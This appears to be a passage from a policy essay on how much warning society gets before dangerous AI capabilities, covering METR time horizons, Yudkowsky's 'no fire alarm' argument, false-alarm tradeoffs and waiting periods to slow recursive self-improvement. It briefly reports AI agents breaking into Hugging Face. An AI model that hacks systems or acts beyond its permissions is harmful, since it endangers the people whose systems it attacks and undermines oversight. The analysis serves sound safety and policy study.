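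| Delay | What can take this long | Growth in time horizon | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | One METR test | 8% | 13 hours |
| 11 weeks | METR's investigation at Anthropic | 51% | 18 hours |
| 180 days | A fairly quick joint response (assumed) | 2.6-fold | 32 hours |
| 24 months | A new law | 50-fold | About 600 hours |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 40 hours. If people treat a 12-hour horizon as the warning sign, they have about 224 days to respond, so a response that takes 180 days would finish in time. If they wait for a 24-hour horizon, they have about 95 days, and the same response would finish nearly three months too late.

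These figures are rough. METR says on its page, last updated in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 600 hours in the table is arithmetic, not a forecast. In November METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

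A skeptic could argue that there is much more time than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 21 months but improve just as fast. More importantly, OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts, and slower growth would give people more time after every warning sign. But four months is a short period to judge from, and messy office work may be a poor guide to tasks with a clear measure of success, such as breaking into a computer.

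### The argument that there is no fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that no sign will make it clear to everyone, in time to prepare, that general AI is close. Some people expect such a sign and think serious preparation can wait until it appears.

Yudkowsky begins by explaining what a fire alarm does. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and so they reassure one another. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows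 that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

One reader objected that people obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. Society could therefore choose a fairly arbitrary AI result and practise responding to it. If-then commitments are an attempt at this, and OpenAI's quick tightening of security around Astra in August suggests that a drill can work inside one company. Rival companies and governments would find it much harder to rehearse a response they had to make together.

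Yudkowsky's next premise is that important inventions often seem decades away, even to leading scientists, five years before they arrive. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but he flew in 1903. In a MetaFilter discussion of the 2017 essay, a reader replied that AI has the opposite history, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The complaint is fair, because a list of inventions that surprised their inventors leaves out the widely expected ones that were never built.

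The premise has a better defence than the historical list. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. Similarly, a forecaster who says every year that general AI is 20 years away could be reasoning correctly and still give no warning. But this holds only if nothing observable changes as the event approaches, and AI does change observably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in November after METR's findings about Anthropic. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. So forecasters do respond to signs, although this date is still decades earlier than the one the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave before the summer.

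The essay also argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so an ordinary scientist who sees no advance coming has little reason to feel reassured. One reader answered that not seeing one is still weak evidence that none is coming. Both points are right, but this evidence gets weaker as companies do more of their work in private.

A related premise is that people judge how far off an achievement is by how hard it would be with today's tools, even though researchers will have better ones. This is a good reason to distrust intuition but a weaker reason to distrust trends, because every past doubling of the time horizon came from better tools, and the trend already reflects that improvement.

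Finally, Yudkowsky argues that people have not agreed on any sign and probably won't until very late. The record since 2017 mostly supports him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* recounts that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and making art as signs that general AI was near, and that AI achieved each without convincing most people that it was. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted "strong AGI" as a sign in 2025, but that sign would come late, as Yudkowsky predicted.

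Yudkowsky concludes that people should start work now. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would think it sensible to ignore it for the first twenty-five. A reader objected that, unlike the spaceship, general AI has not been sighted and might never arrive. The objection doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's more modest demand that anyone who proposes to wait should have a schedule of what work will start, when, and how long it will take. Similarly, a skeptic who proposes a warning sign should also say how much notice it would give.

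The argument is strongest for general AI, which has no agreed definition and no single test. It is weaker for a specific danger such as automated hacking, where companies have set thresholds and at least one company has acted on its own.

### Where the time goes

Many safety tests take place shortly before a model's release, when the company's own staff may already have used it for weeks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on a research model unavailable to the public. Outside tests come even later. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it has too few staff to test every model. In May its list of models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Metavert's table had no newer frontier models by October.

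Capability can also jump between one model and the next. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later and had one of about 12 hours. At the usual rate, that increase would have taken more than five months. A company with a threshold at eight hours would have gone from a model safely below it to one well above it, with no model in between to give warning. However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody knows how large the jump was. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found no very large jumps in the first eight months of 2025, even though companies had greatly expanded their training. A sensible policy would allow for jumps without assuming they are usual.

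Confirming a warning sign may take longer than detecting it, as with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

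In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Outsiders cannot easily decide who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions prolong the disagreement. If the time horizon has also begun to double twice as fast, it will grow nearly sevenfold during a 180-day delay, instead of 2.6-fold.

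When a company discloses a warning sign late, months can pass before anyone outside it starts to confirm the sign. The Australian government, for example, learned in September of a breach in June. Reaching agreement takes even longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Measured harm is the slowest warning sign to appear. Criminals have to learn to use a new model, victims have to notice what happened, and investigators have to establish that AI made a difference. By the time the damage appears in crime statistics, the model responsible may be several generations old. These statistics are good evidence of whether earlier warnings were right, but they are a poor basis for deciding when to act against a harm that grows quickly.

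Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. If testers find a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can take down its own copy but not the others. Developers therefore have to finish testing such a model before publication and allow for better elicitation methods that people will discover afterwards.

### The evidence dilemma

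Governments face the same timing problem, known as the evidence dilemma, because AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate, or, if AI speeds up AI research, accelerate dramatically. A government therefore cannot tell whether acting early would waste effort or waiting would leave the public unprotected.

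Choosing to wait also has lasting effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early decisions about a technology and its rules can shape both for a long time. While a government waits, companies build products that customers come to depend on, which makes later rules more expensive.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also point out that demanding proof first creates a circular problem, because companies hold much of the evidence about their models. A government that will not require disclosure until it has strong evidence of danger may never see the evidence that would justify the requirement.

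The history of the tobacco industry, which the California report uses as an example, shows how long action can lag behind evidence. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964, and cigarette packets in the United States did not carry a health warning until 1966. Most of the delay came after scientists had detected the danger, while tobacco companies publicly disputed findings that their own research increasingly supported.

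The history of tobacco supports disclosure more than it supports assuming that AI is dangerous. The evidence against cigarettes was already strong when tobacco companies attacked it, but the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is still indirect.

The California report proposes a wider definition of evidence, which avoids some of the dilemma by including modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. This seems right, since a catastrophe can't be prevented after it happens. But a simulation depends on its assumptions, and a skeptic who rejects them will not accept the result just because a government has classified it as evidence.

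### The cost of false alarms

Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI down, but it also contains one of the best reasons to hesitate. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, an unnecessary one-year delay would cause many deaths, even though nobody could identify the people who died because of it.

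False alarms also damage credibility, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede in describing the Lemoine effect. The extent of the damage depends partly on how much people have to do in response. Yudkowsky writes that he cannot remember a fire alarm that signaled a real fire, but he still leaves the building, because leaving takes only a few minutes. People would be less patient with an alarm that shut down an industry.

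Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to prediction. They want societies to get better at absorbing whatever shocks come, for example through stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. These measures would be useful even if the worst forecasts were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

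Resilience lengthens the time between a warning sign and the harm, or makes the harm smaller. If hospitals have already repaired their software, everyone has longer to respond to a new model that can hack. This argument is strong when applied to cyberattacks and weaker for dangers that defenders cannot practise against. Resilience also takes time to build, so people who rely on it still need to know whether they have two years or twenty.

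The balance between false alarms and misses depends on the threshold. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The harmless models score 50 on average and the dangerous ones 70, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Alarm at a score of | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are false | Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 |
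|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 1 | 7% | 841 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 29% | 520 |
| 60 | 16 | 143 | 63% | 303 |
| 50 | 2 | 450 | 82% | 470 |

The best of these thresholds is 70 if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, 60 if it is ten times as bad, and 50 if it is a hundred times as bad. Two people can therefore accept the same test and the same scores but disagree about the score at which to act.

These figures don't include the credibility lost through false alarms. With the alarm at 50, more than four alarms in five are false, and people who start ignoring them will miss dangerous models that the test has caught. A low threshold is easier to sustain if the response to an alarm is inexpensive, such as further testing. A better test would reduce both kinds of error. If the dangerous models scored 80 on average, an alarm at 65 would miss about 7 of them and flag about 60 harmless ones.

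### Margins, early signs and duties to report

Karnofsky's buffer gains time by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours and the response takes 180 days, the alarm should be set at about 15 hours. If the response is a law that takes two years, the alarm should be set at about 48 minutes. GPT-5 was already well past that level in August 2025, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. To respond in time, a legislature has to pass the law before the warning sign appears and write the trigger into it.

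Measurement error can use up most of a 180-day margin. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to about 155 days of progress.

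Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take thirty. An alarm triggered when AI can do three-minute tasks would therefore give only a little more warning than one set at thirty minutes, although it looks ten times as cautious.

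Some measures can give warning before a model is finished. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would track perplexity during training and agree not to go below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, misses improvements made after the main stage of training, and does not correspond to any particular danger. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one measure among several but warns that companies could game it. Reaching a set perplexity would be a better reason to start testing early than a sole reason to stop training.

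Reporting requirements shorten the time needed to detect and confirm a warning sign. The California report recommends a system for reporting harmful events after release, partly because existing regulators may already have the authority to deal with some of these events.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes laws to slow recursive self-improvement, the most dangerous part of AI development. In this process, AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. The laws would make a developer that had trained a much more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

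Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

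The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, has estimated how much time each of these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers the first three measures in the table, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers the fourth.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one model's main training by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
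| Waiting 14 days after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| From January 2027, limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | About a year |

The first three estimates are medians. Six weeks of delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This estimate is compatible with Amodei's description, because a delay can put a company at a real disadvantage against its rivals while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

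A waiting period does more because it applies again with each new AI model, so the delays accumulate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and these proposals fall well short of that. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

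All these estimates are based on the assumption that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. Lifland says the waiting-period figures are highly uncertain, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Someone who expects AI research to run into other limits, such as a shortage of computing power, should give the exact numbers little weight. They should also expect waiting to delay a company's research less, because using its newest model would speed up that research only a little.

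The waiting period would also let testers finish their work before a new model starts to shape its successor, a benefit these forecasts do not measure. METR's usual test would fit into even a 14-day wait if nothing went wrong. The investigation at Anthropic took 77 days, and another that long would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.
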